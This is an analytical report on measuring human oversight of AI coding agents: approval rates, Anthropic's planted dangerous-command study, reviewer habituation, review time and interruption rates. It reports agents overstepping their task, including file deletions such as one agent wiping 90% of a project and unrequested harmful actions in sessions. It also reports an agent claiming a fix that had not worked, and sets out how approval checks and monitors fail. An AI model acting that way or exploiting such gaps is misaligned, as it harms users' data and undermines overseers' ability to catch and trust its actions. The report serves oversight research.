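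Suppose 100 new users run one session each. Under the old default, 20 turn off the prompts and 80 leave the settings alone, so 20% of sessions run without manual approval. Under the new default, 10 switch back to Manual and 90 leave the settings alone, including the 20 who would have turned off the prompts. The share of sessions without manual approval rises to 90%, even though users trust the agent no more than before.

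The relationship with experience could even reverse. Vorwerck quotes an engineer at the payroll company Gusto who uses auto mode for most work but switches out of it to check each call by hand when a session touches production infrastructure. If experienced users learn to do this and beginners don't, a chart like the February one would slope downwards.

Allow-rules also become a less reliable measure of how many commands skip approval. Auto mode ignores rules broad enough to permit any code, but leaves them in the settings file and applies them again when the user switches to another mode. The share of users with such a rule could therefore keep growing while the rules let through fewer commands.

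Vorwerck also reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default. Her article came out a week before the switch, when most people in auto mode had presumably chosen it, perhaps because they had long tasks to run. The same comparison made after the switch would also include everyone who kept the default settings.

Anthropic has since extended the default. From version 2.1.283, auto mode is the built-in starting mode for terminal sessions and the extension for the code editor VS Code, on every plan and provider. Organisations with Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the American health-privacy law, still start in Manual. Since a later version, unattended runs also start in Manual if nobody sets a mode for them, and they refuse any call that needs approval and doesn't have it. This change would raise the number of refusals in the logs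 even if agents behaved as before.

On 22 October Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on Pro, Max and Team plans. Many users of those apps aren't programmers, so a rate that pools them with Claude Code users would be hard to compare with previously published rates.

Users don't always choose the mode their sessions run in. Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, made auto mode the default for all 550 employees. Anthropic's *Claude Code Updates & Release Notes* lists a fix for a bug where pressing Enter an extra time at the end of setup accepted the offer to make auto mode the default.

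The harness has the information to separate these cases. At the start of a terminal session, Claude Code takes the mode from a command-line option if there is one, then from a settings file, and otherwise from the built-in default. If Anthropic published the share of sessions in each mode, broken down by these three sources, readers could see how much of a change came from users and administrators and how much from the new default. The staggered rollout also allows a rough comparison between subscribers who got the new default in August and Enterprise customers who kept the old one longer, although the two groups probably already had different habits.

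## Whether human approval catches dangerous actions

Counting the actions that skip human approval is useful only if requiring approval stops some dangerous actions. An approval log records that a prompt appeared and which option somebody chose. It doesn't record whether that person read the request, understood what it would do and was prepared to refuse it, all of which oversight requires. In the formula for expected accidents, the log therefore helps to estimate q, the share of actions reviewed, but not c, the reviewer's chance of blocking a dangerous action.

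### Approval rates

In March 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts. By August it reported 97% and took this as a sign that many users approve prompts by reflex, though it acknowledged that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. The approval rate alone doesn't show whether users approve by reflex or because the commands are safe.

An approval rate doesn't show how many dangerous actions reviewers catch. Suppose agents make 10,000 requests, ten of them dangerous. One reviewer refuses all ten, along with 290 harmless requests that seem pointless or badly aimed. Another refuses one dangerous request and 299 harmless ones. Both approve 97% of requests. A reviewer who refused only the ten dangerous requests would approve 99.9%, so 97% isn't especially high when danger is this rare.

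Most refusals probably have little to do with danger. In Wu and colleagues' survey of 203 developers, 65% said they step in when the agent has misunderstood the task or is heading the wrong way, but only 34% said they do so when it is about to run a risky or destructive command.

The approval rate rose from 93% to 97% in about five months, so the refusal rate more than halved. Users may have grown tired of the prompts, or the agents may have started making better requests. The mix of prompts also changed as Anthropic revised its built-in lists and users added their own rules. Anthropic doesn't say which users or periods the two figures cover, so the size of the change is uncertain.

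Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval and 3% of single permission requests. Anthropic infers that people read plans more closely. That may be right, but each plan also bundles many decisions, and rejecting a plan is an ordinary way to ask for a better draft. Even if people read each step of a plan no more carefully than a permission request, and objected to each step 3% of the time independently of the others, they would find a step to reject in about 39% of 16-step plans.

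To tell careless approval from harmless requests, a researcher needs to know which requests were dangerous. The simplest way is to plant one.

### The experiment with 1,053 testers

To test whether human approval catches dangerous actions, Anthropic had a research firm recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study, run in an environment built for it. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the firm recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so nothing dangerous ran. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what.

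People refused the command in 143 of 1,053 cases, or 13.6%. The machine reviewer in Anthropic's auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reported that the machine blocked 800 commands that people approved and allowed six that people refused.

| | Person refused | Person approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine reviewer blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Machine reviewer allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
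| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The people refused only six of the 116 commands that the machine missed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the number caught from 937 to 943. With a sample of this size, the headline figure has a margin of error of only about two percentage points.

Testers also blocked fewer dangerous commands as prompts accumulated. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the machine's rate stayed flat. In ordinary use, Claude Code's users refuse 3% of prompts. If the testers refused harmless prompts about that often, then late in a session their refusals had almost nothing to do with whether the command was dangerous. This is a guess, because Anthropic gives no refusal rate for the testers' ordinary prompts.

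Fatigue probably explains much of the fall, but Anthropic doesn't say how the study chose when to make the swap. If it chose at random, the fall reflects the number of prompts testers had seen. Otherwise, the testers who had seen 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

### Reasons to doubt the 13.6%

Anthropic paid for the study and published it a week before making machine review the default, a decision the result supported. It has not released the list of commands, the data from each session or a description of the testers' experience. The announcement calls them professional testers, while the chart that Willison reproduced calls them developers. Their experience matters because someone who seldom works with shell commands may not recognise a dangerous one even after reading it carefully.

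The testers also had nothing of their own to lose. A developer who approves a deletion at work may lose a week's code, but a tester could reasonably have assumed that the study environment was disposable. That would make the measured catch rate lower than the rate in real work. However, two features of the design would make it higher, because people tend to be more careful when they know they are being evaluated, and real dangerous requests are often less obvious than the ones in the study.

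In a simulation with a general-purpose assistant, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) found that people asked about every action blocked 59.6% of those that went beyond the task, so the 13.6% figure does not hold in every setting.

The comparison with the machine also depends on the kind of human reviewer. Anthropic set out to test an average user clicking through prompts. In March, it had written that the machine reviewer is "arguably a regression" for someone who manually approves every action with care. The experiment doesn't contradict this, since it had no group of careful reviewers.

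Anthropic has some evidence from real work, where users had something at stake. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to let it use their data. A model then graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Among manually approved sessions, 6.3% contained an unrequested action at least as severe as deleting rows from a production database, compared with 2.4% of auto-mode sessions.

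This weakly supports the experiment. People chose their own modes, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and the flagging may have worked differently in each mode. It is also unclear whether a person approved each harmful action in the manual sessions, since a standing rule could have allowed some without a prompt.

Willison, who does not work for Anthropic, accepts the main conclusion. He wrote that confirmation fatigue is real and that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't produce safe behaviour, but noted that the machine still missed 11%. He called for independent confirmation of a different claim in the same announcement, about prompt injection. The experiment on human approval needs independent replication at least as much, because it is the only large direct measurement of how often people catch dangerous actions when coding agents ask for approval.

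### What developers say they do

The developers whom Wu and colleagues surveyed were describing their own work, where the stakes were real. The survey covered how often they approved seven kinds of action without close review. Of the 203 developers, 64% said they often did so for at least one kind. The share who said they often did so was lowest for reading secrets and other sensitive files, at 21%, and highest for using the internet, outside services or connected tools, at 36%.

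Developers who carefully reviewed an agent's code were not clearly more careful about approving its actions. Of the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 64 (61%) often approved at least one kind of action without close review. The share among other developers was 67%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. However, developers who read diffs were less likely than others to approve four kinds of action, including destructive commands, without close review. A diff gives a reviewer something concrete to check, which a command awaiting approval usually doesn't.

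Developers who knew about the risks didn't review actions more closely either. Among those who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after the researchers controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported more approvals without close review than other developers did, for six of the seven kinds of action.

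The 61% sounds worse than it is, because it includes anyone who reported often skipping close review for at least one of seven kinds of action. For any single kind, most developers did not often skip it. A quick approval can also be sensible when the request is familiar and the stakes are low. The survey didn't ask which commands people had allowed in advance.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked 107 practitioners how they handle approval requests. Of these, 47.7% said they read them carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A quarter said they focus on the command or the title of the request. The sample came from the researchers' contacts and social media, so the percentages are rough, and people tend to overstate how careful they are.

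Of these practitioners, 76.6% said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. But in an experiment, 86% of people approved a clearly dangerous command. The participants may have been less careful than working developers, or developers may overestimate how careful they are. A simpler possibility is that people who skim a request may not notice that it is a deletion, and so don't look harder at it.

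### Prompts that are hard to judge

Some approvals fail even when the person reads the request. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports, dated February 2024 to March 2026, of agents overwriting, deleting or leaking files, or of flaws that would let them do so. Most came from issues that users filed on the code-sharing site GitHub. The researchers judged human review a contributing cause in 105 reports. In 80 of those, the user had let actions run without asking, and in 31 the prompt didn't give the user enough information to make a decision. Six reports had both problems.

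In one of their examples, the task was to replace a single word in a file one folder above the project. Codex asked permission to run a one-line script that checked whether the file existed, printed an error if it didn't, replaced the word, and then searched the file for the old and new words. The permission prompt also included an option to turn off all future prompts for the editing command.

Short commands can be just as hard to judge. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes two projects in which an agent proposes the same command to clear out old build files and rebuild the software. In one, the command deletes only files that the rebuild will recreate, and in the other it deletes the source code and the project's history. The difference comes from a configuration file that the approval prompt doesn't show.

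Paying closer attention would not solve this, because the reviewer doesn't have the necessary information. The same team tested six existing safeguards, most of which judge only the text of requests and commands, on tasks where the harm was hidden inside a tool. Harm occurred in at least 35% of the tasks with each safeguard, and fatigue can't explain this because the safeguards are software. With the team's own system, which first runs the command in a sandbox and reports what it did, the figure was 7.8%. The team built both this system and the benchmark, but that doesn't change the point about missing information. The 1,053 testers saw commands that were dangerous on their face, so their 13.6% figure doesn't cover failures of this kind.

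Zhong and colleagues' reports can't be used to estimate how often people catch dangerous actions, because people rarely report a command they refused. In one report, a user of the coding agent Cursor turned off its deletion protection so that it could clear up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

### Habituation

The fall from 17% to 5% matches older computer security research on habituation, the tendency to respond less and less to a signal seen repeatedly. Wu and colleagues cite a 2015 brain-imaging study by Anderson and others, which examined whether warnings that change their appearance reduce the effect. Salerno and colleagues cite studies of Android permission requests, which found that people paid them limited attention and often didn't understand them. Salerno and colleagues also surveyed practitioners, 33.6% of whom said they had become less careful about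 agents' requests over time.

Field data on coding agents is scarcer, and the best of it concerns finished code. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests on GitHub, for a total of 11,429 reviews over about seven months. Between the first and second halves of each person's reviews, the share approving the code rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the share requesting changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% between the first and last tenths of each person's reviews. Approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell over roughly the same period, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general.

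Yu and colleagues think habituation explains this better than justified trust, mainly because reviewers who approved more also commented less. But better code would produce the same pattern, since it deserves more approvals and gives reviewers less to comment on. The agents received updates during the study, and the researchers had no measure of code quality. The planted commands in Anthropic's experiment avoid this problem because approving one was always a mistake, however good the agent had become.

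### Effective oversight

Effective oversight estimates the fraction of dangerous actions that human approval stops. It is the share of actions that people review (q) multiplied by their catch rate (c). In the earlier example, people reviewed half of 10,000 actions and caught half of the dangerous ones they saw, so effective oversight was 25% and 7.5 of the ten dangerous actions got through. At a catch rate of 13.6%, effective oversight would be 6.8% and 9.3 of the ten would get through.

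Reviewing fewer actions also does less harm when reviewers catch a smaller share of the dangerous ones. In that example, cutting the reviewed share from a half to a tenth let two more dangerous actions through. At the lower catch rate, the same cut would raise the number let through only from 9.3 to 9.9.

In this calculation, q should be the share of *dangerous* actions that people review, which may be much higher than the share of all actions they review. At a catch rate of 13.6%, the date-format session's 0.2 reviews per call give effective oversight of 2.7%. Excluding searches and file reads raises the rate to 0.67 reviews per call and effective oversight to 9.1%, which is the right figure if all the dangerous actions were among the remaining calls.

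The catch rate also depends on how often the harness prompts for approval. *Oversight Has a Capacity*, a 2026 paper, models reviewers who tire and finds that prompting more often can be less safe. The paper's result is calculated from scored data, with no human subjects. Anthropic's two figures allow a rough version of the calculation. If an agent makes 100 requests in a session, one of them dangerous and equally likely to come at any point, and a person catches 17% of dangerous requests among the first 50 prompts and 5% after that, the person has an 11% chance of catching the dangerous one.

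| Requests shown to the person | Chance that the person sees the dangerous one | Catch rate | Effective oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 100% | 11% | 11% |
| The 40 that look riskiest | 90% | 17% | 15% |
| 40 chosen at random | 40% | 17% | 7% |

The 11% in the first row is the average of 17% and 5%. The 90% in the second row is an assumption about how well the harness picks out risky requests. Removing 60 prompts makes the session safer only if the remaining 40 include the dangerous request at least 65% of the time. If the harness picks no better than chance, the cut makes the session more dangerous. The sudden drop after 50 prompts is also an assumption, since Anthropic published only the early and late rates. A gradual decline would change the numbers somewhat, as would a catch rate that recovers after a break.

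Even the best row leaves 85% of dangerous requests to some other safeguard, such as a sandbox or a backup.

Anthropic's figures from everyday use don't include a human catch rate, so calculating effective oversight for a particular team requires measuring that team's rate. An employer could copy the experiment by occasionally replacing the text of a real prompt with a dangerous command that never runs. With 100 planted prompts and a true catch rate near 13.6%, the estimate would usually be within seven percentage points of the truth, which is close enough to distinguish a team that catches one in eight dangerous commands from a team that catches half. Planted prompts would have to be rare, because people who learn that some alarming prompts are fake may start to approve the real ones.

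## Time spent reviewing agent work

A ratio that counts reviews gives a one-second click the same weight as half an hour of careful reading. Minutes of attention would be a better numerator, but researchers can rarely observe them. They mostly have timestamps, which show when something happened but not what the reviewer was doing in between.

### Three ways to time a review

Approval latency is the time between a permission prompt appearing and a person answering it. Review time per change is the time a person spends examining a finished piece of work, usually a pull request. Review time per line is review time per change divided by the number of lines changed.

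Long approval times are hard to interpret, since someone who takes 40 minutes to approve a command may have been reading the script or doing something else. Short ones are more informative, because nobody can read an unfamiliar 60-word script in a second. But a quick approval is reasonable when the command is the same test run the person has approved all week.

Averages hide most of the variation in review time. Suppose a developer answers 95 prompts in two seconds each and five in 40 seconds each. The median response time is two seconds and the mean is 3.9. If one of the quick prompts instead goes unanswered during a 45-minute lunch, the mean rises to about 31 seconds, though the developer was no more careful. The share of answers given too quickly for the person to have read the prompt would be a better measure of review.

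Review time per change does not account for the size of the change, and review time per line treats all lines alike. Three lines that change who can log in may need an hour of review, while 3,000 lines of regenerated files need hardly any. The project histories that researchers collect from GitHub show when someone opened, commented on, approved or merged a pull request, but not when a reviewer started or stopped reading. Studies of "review time" therefore mostly measure elapsed time, which includes waiting.

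There is even less evidence on approval latency, the time users take to answer an agent's permission prompt. The literature cited so far on these prompts includes no public dataset of it, although a harness could easily record when each prompt appeared and when the user answered.

### A proposed test from finance

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a working draft, proposes that banks consider latency when classifying their agents. Hsu is a former acting head of the US federal bank regulator. The paper defines five tiers of autonomy. At tier T2, a person approves every material action, so a loan-origination agent, for example, pauses before each write to the bank's systems. At T3, the agent handles the whole task and asks for help when it is uncertain.

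Under the proposal, a bank can claim T2 only if its approval log shows that reviewers take time, sometimes edit what the agent proposes and sometimes reject it. If the log shows reflexive approval, the agent counts as T3 even if the software requires approval. The draft suggests five kinds of evidence, and each has a weakness.

| Evidence | What it could show about the loan agent's reviewer | How it could mislead |
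|---|---|---|
| Time to approval | Whether the reviewer had time to read the request | An absent reviewer looks careful |
| Edit rate | Whether the reviewer corrects the agent's entries | A good agent needs few corrections |
| Rejection rate | Whether the reviewer ever refuses | Refusals may have nothing to do with risk |
| Display of the affected resource | Whether the prompt named the applicant's record | The reviewer may not read it |
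| Planted wrong actions | How many errors the reviewer catches | Reviewers may learn to spot the plants |

The planted actions are the most useful measure because the others, such as approval rates, don't distinguish a careless reviewer from one supervising an excellent agent. If a reviewer approves 500 requests in two seconds each and still catches nine out of ten planted errors, the speed doesn't matter much. Hsu and colleagues want the planted actions to be harmless but materially wrong, such as an income figure that doesn't match the applicant's documents. That is a harder test than Anthropic's experiment, where the planted commands were obviously dangerous.

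The draft's tier definitions give no figure for how fast or uniform approvals must be to count as reflexive, only a statement that these measures "may be important to consider". Two banks could therefore classify the same log differently. Staff who know the bank is timing them can also easily game the latency measure by waiting ten seconds before clicking.

### One company's doubled output

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a mid-sized business-software company that set out to double its output with AI. In June 2025 its chief technology officer asked engineers to double the number of merged pull requests per person within a year. Company data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In the final month, the average active developer opened 44.3 pull requests, 2.09 times the early-2025 figure. Total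 pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so the average load per reviewer roughly doubled.

| Share of pull requests | Before the surge | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

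The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout the period, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers may have read these changes carefully, but an approval without comment doesn't show whether they did.

The researchers also compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. Those the company labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging. This interval doesn't directly measure reading time, because it starts when a reviewer first comments or approves. Any reading before that counts as waiting, and a pull request approved without comment and merged at once has an interval of almost zero.

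Other measures of review effort are mixed. AI-written pull requests drew about 9% more human comments but no more rounds of revision, but *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-written code than on human-written code.

The company's overall speed is misleading for a different reason. The slowest tenth of pull requests took at least 66 hours at the 2025 peak, and this figure then fell because fewer pull requests received written human comments, not because reviewers had caught up. Among pull requests that did receive such comments, the slowest tenth still took around 73 hours or more in 2026, compared with about 63 before the surge.

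The share of pull requests that undid earlier ones fell slightly, and developers were not disproportionately likely to open a bug fix after merging AI-written code. He and colleagues interpret this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but say they can't rule out that quality suffered. Their measures miss defects that nobody has found yet, and the company may have used AI for safer changes. The company also adopted AI unusually eagerly and set no limits on AI spending, so other companies may see smaller gains in output.

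### A million pull requests on GitHub

Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review*, examined 1.02 million reviewed pull requests from 207 open-source projects between May 2022 and February 2026. They compared each project before it had AI reviewers, after simple language-model reviewers joined, and after agents that can explore the code and run tools joined. They measured "review efficiency" as the days from opening a pull request to the final decision, per thousand lines changed.

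In the 46% of projects that adopted AI reviewers gradually, review time fell from 8.5 days per thousand lines to 6.0 in the agent period. In the 32% that moved quickly to agent reviewers, it fell from 10.4 to 5.9. The remaining projects, which had adopted language-model reviewers early and heavily, showed no significant change.

Dividing decision time by the size of a change can create an apparent speed-up when changes get larger. A change decided after one day scores ten days per thousand lines if it has 100 lines, and five if it has 200. Size probably doesn't explain the whole fall, because the share of changes over 500 lines stayed flat and fewer pull requests waited more than two days. Still, the measure shows how soon projects made decisions, not how long anyone spent on them. Where an agent commented first or several agents took part, agents did the inspection in 75% to 95% of cases,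 and a person then typically added one short comment. In one case, the reviewer wrote that they couldn't reproduce the bug but the change looked reasonable, and the project merged it.

The researchers also looked for "review smells", warning signs such as very large changes or missing descriptions. These appeared in 69% to 76% of human-only reviews and 78% to 94% of reviews involving AI. Most of the gap comes from one smell, in which the same reviewer handles at least half of an author's pull requests. An AI reviewer that reviews every pull request triggers this smell automatically, so the gap is weak evidence that reviews got worse. The researchers present all these results only as associations.

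The study of habituation by Yu and colleagues shows most clearly that elapsed time is a poor measure of attention. Between the first and second halves of each person's reviews of agent-written code, the median time from a pull request's opening to its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, while reviewers approved more and commented less. The researchers favor the explanation that pull requests waited longer in the queue and then got less active inspection.

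### Pull requests merged without human review

Counting the changes that got no human review avoids the timing problem, but the results vary widely. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) examined the histories of 2,860 public repositories that contained both agent-written and human-written pull requests. In mid-2025, over half of the merged agent-written pull requests had received no human review. By February 2026 the share was about 12%, slightly below the steady 14% for human-written ones. Over the same period, the median time to merge an agent's pull request rose from about 20 minutes to two or three hours, compared with roughly eight hours for a person's. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) also finds that agents' pull requests merge faster, but describes the difference as negligible.

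By contrast, human review became less common at the company He and colleagues studied. The two trends aren't directly comparable, since the company's figures cover all pull requests and include a deliberate shift to automated review. The GitHub result also depends on the calculation. With each project weighted equally, an average of 34.5% of agent-written pull requests had no human review over the whole period.

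In 40.1% of agent-written pull requests, the only person in the discussion was the developer who had started the agent. In 21.5% of human-written pull requests, the only person was the author. Agarwal and colleagues consider two readings of this difference defensible. If the agent is the author, the developer is an independent reviewer, and independent review is more common than it is for human-written code. If the agent is a tool, the developer is checking their own work, and independent review is much rarer than it is for human-written code.

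*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that 71% of the agent-written pull requests in its sample received a recorded review, but 58% of those reviewed had only AI reviewers. People therefore took part in recorded reviews of about 30% of all the pull requests, and about a quarter of the human comments were instructions to agents. The paper notes that maintainers may also inspect code without leaving a record.

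The human involvement visible on GitHub also varies by tool. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) reports a manual inspection of 364 merged pull requests, 79.1% of which showed no feedback exchange or reviewer edits. People had visibly taken part in 29 of the 49 written by GitHub's Copilot, but in only one of the 167 written by Codex. Codex users may have revised the work in their own sessions before opening the pull request, and GitHub doesn't record those revisions.

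### Automated code review

Companies have responded to the growing volume of code with automated review, in which an AI model reads a proposed change and comments on it as a colleague would. These tools review finished code, whereas the machine reviewers in Codex and Claude Code approve or block individual actions before they run.

OpenAI runs an AI code reviewer on every internal pull request. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a response to agents writing code faster than people can thoroughly check it. The reviewer found more serious problems and raised fewer false alarms when it could access the whole project and run code than when it saw only the diff.

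The team chose to miss some bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, because developers stop using noisy tools. It calculates a comment's value by multiplying the chance that it is correct by the time it would save, then subtracting the time a person needs to check it and the chance that it is wrong times the time a false alarm wastes. For example, a comment might have a 60% chance of identifying a bug that would waste an hour, take five minutes to check, and waste another ten minutes if it is wrong. Its value is 36 − 5 − 4 = 27 minutes, so it is worth posting. A complaint about naming with a 90% chance of being right and a benefit of two minutes is worth 1.8 − 5 − 1 = −4.2 minutes, so the reviewer should not post it.

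This saves human attention, but it makes a lack of comments less reassuring. The reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by the cloud version of Codex. It posted nothing on the other 64%, which could mean the code was fine or the reviewer wasn't confident enough to comment. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams could start treating a clean review as a guarantee.

Authors changed their code in response to 46% of the AI reviewer's comments on Codex-written pull requests, compared with 53% on human-written ones. A change doesn't prove that the comment was right, especially since authors often had Codex help make it. On a set of known bugs, the reviewer also found a smaller share in Codex-written code than in human-written code, and its performance on Codex-written code dropped faster when it had less computation. One possible reason is that the same underlying model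 wrote and reviewed the code, and may overlook the same things twice. The test includes only bugs that people had already noticed. The team reports that fewer merged pull requests now need later fixes, but gives no figure.

Results outside OpenAI are less encouraging. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) covers 3,109 pull requests and reports that projects merged 45% of those reviewed only by automated tools, against 68% of those reviewed only by people. Maintainers may leave pull requests they don't want to the bots, which would produce the same gap. The study also found that much of the automated feedback was noise.

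### Twice the changes in the same hours

Suppose a team spends 20 hours a week reviewing 40 changes, or 30 minutes each. If agents double the number of changes to 80 and the team's hours stay the same, each change gets 15 minutes. If the median change also grows from 35 to 61 lines, as it did at the company that He and colleagues studied, review time per line falls from about 51 seconds to 15.

Teams can maintain quality if something makes up for the lost review time. Suppose each change contains one defect on average, and reviewers catch 60% of defects in 30 minutes and 40% in 15 minutes. (These rates are invented, and the true relation will vary by team.) Before the doubling, reviewers missed 0.4 defects per change, or 16 a week. Afterwards they miss 0.6 per change, or 48 a week. The table shows how large each of three remedies would have to be on its own.

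| Remedy | To return to 0.4 defects per change | To return to 16 defects a week |
|---|---|---|
| Changes contain fewer defects | A third fewer | Two-thirds fewer |
| An automated reviewer catches defects that people miss | A third of them | Two-thirds of them |
| The team spends 30 minutes on half the changes and skips the rest | Skipped changes average at most 0.4 defects | Skipped changes contain no defects |

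The second column applies if the extra changes are worth having at the old defect rate. The third is much more demanding and applies if what matters is the total number of failures users face. The automated reviewer contributes little if it mostly finds defects that a person would have found anyway.

A team that skips review of some changes needs to know which ones are safe. Open-source projects seem to judge this to some extent. In Agarwal and colleagues' sample, the projects that merged agent-written changes without review skipped review for 69% of changes to tests but only 25% of bug fixes.

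At the company He and colleagues studied, pull requests per developer rose 1.8-fold, while those that undid earlier work rose an estimated 1.4-fold. If reversals are a fair proxy for defects, the company met the standard in the second column but not the third.

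## Human interruptions and the agent's own questions

A person reviewing finished code can only correct what an agent has already done. While the agent is working, its run can stop early because a person interrupts or the agent asks a question. *SWE-chat* (2026), a public collection of real coding sessions, has examples of both. In one session, a user asked for a change to a README, a project's introductory text file, and the agent started running installation commands. The user interrupted and repeated the request word for word. In another, the agent paused, offered a choice of workflows and waited for an answer.

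An interruption depends on a person watching and noticing a reason to step in, while a question depends on the agent recognising that it needs help. Some measures count both as human interventions. VirtusLab's *Agent Autonomy Score*, a consultancy's guide, does this, so asking sensible questions lowers an agent's score just as having to be stopped does.

### Rates per turn and per session

The interruption rate per turn is the share of turns that a person stops before the agent finishes. The question rate per turn is the share that the agent ends with a question. The rates per session are the average numbers of interruptions and questions in a session. The table shows how the per-turn and per-session rates can diverge for an invented team whose sessions get shorter.

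| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Turns per session | 10 | 4 |
| Interruptions per turn | 5% | 9% |
| Interruptions per session | 0.5 | 0.36 |
| Questions per turn | 4% | 12% |
| Questions per session | 0.4 | 0.48 |

The team interrupts a larger share of turns but less often per session. Over the same period, the agent asks questions in a larger share of turns and more often per session.

Questions also lower the interruption rate by adding turns, because each one ends a turn and the answer starts another. A session with ten turns and one interruption has a rate of 10%. If a new model does the same work but stops to ask five questions, the session has 15 turns and the rate falls to 6.7%, although the person still interrupted once.

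### Interruptions by experience

In its February 2026 study, Anthropic found that people with around ten Claude Code sessions interrupted Claude in 5% of turns, while more experienced users did so in around 9%. The Decoder, in *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, wrote of the same figures that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". The increase is about four percentage points, or about 80% in relative terms, so it can reasonably be described as either small or large.

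Anthropic thinks users supervise differently as they gain experience. Newcomers approve each action and rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let Claude run and step in when something goes wrong. If so, some of the rise in interruptions reflects only this change in method. A newcomer who refuses a bad command at the approval prompt and an experienced user who stops the same command halfway have both caught it, but probably only the second counts as an interruption.

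Experienced users may also have longer turns, which give them more to interrupt. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that each prompt set off about five actions when the user seemed to be a novice at the task and 12 when the user seemed to be an expert. If the 5% and 9% interruption rates applied to these two groups, novices would interrupt once per 100 actions and experts 0.75 times. The groups don't really match, because one study sorted people by number of sessions and the other by apparent knowledge of the task. Still, people can interrupt a larger share of turns while interrupting less often per action.

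### Reasons for stopping

Anthropic also had Claude identify common reasons for stops, using 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns.

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To let the user choose between approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or supply technical details it lacked | 32% |
| To collect test results or other diagnostics | 21% | Claude was too slow, had stalled or was doing too much | 17% |
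| To pin down a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They could carry on without more help | 7% |
| To ask for a login or other access it lacked | 12% | They preferred to do the next step themselves | 7% |
| To have an action approved first | 11% | Their requirements had changed | 5% |

Only the most common reason for interrupting Claude clearly involves correcting its work, and that category also includes giving Claude information it lacked. People who stop Claude because it is slow, or because they already have what they need, aren't catching mistakes. The top reason accounts for 32% of interruptions. If that share held for experienced users, who interrupt in 9% of turns, they would interrupt to correct or inform Claude in about 3% of turns.

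The interruption rate also excludes corrections that users make after a turn ends. In another *SWE-chat* example, the agent reported that it had fixed a feature, and the user replied with a screenshot showing that the feature was still broken.

Claude's reasons for stopping partly match what developers want. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% wanted the agent to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to pause when instructions were ambiguous. Of Claude's stops, 11% were for approval and 13% were because of vague requests. But a breakdown of Claude's stops doesn't measure how often it should have stopped and didn't.

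### What "more than twice as often" compares

Anthropic's post makes two different claims about how often Claude asks for clarification. According to the body, Claude asks more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on minimal-complexity tasks. According to the summary, which Kostov copied to an online forum in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)*, Claude asks on the most complex tasks more than twice as often as people interrupt it.

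Both claims can be true. Suppose Claude asks questions in 3% of turns on the simplest tasks and 8% on the hardest, and people interrupt 3.5% of turns on the hardest. On the hardest tasks, Claude then asks 2.7 times as often as on the simplest and 2.3 times as often as people interrupt. If people interrupted 5% of the hardest turns, only the body's claim, which compares the hardest tasks with the simplest, would hold. Anthropic's chart of 500,000 sessions supports the more cautious claim that both rates rise with complexity and Claude's rises faster.

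Anthropic sees this as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty, but cautions that Claude may stop at the wrong moments, ask unnecessary questions or be responding to features such as plan mode. Plan mode could matter a lot because people probably use it more for difficult work, so its built-in stops could make questions more common on hard tasks even if the model exercises no judgment.

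### Fewer interventions inside Anthropic

Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The post doesn't define an intervention, so the fall is hard to interpret.

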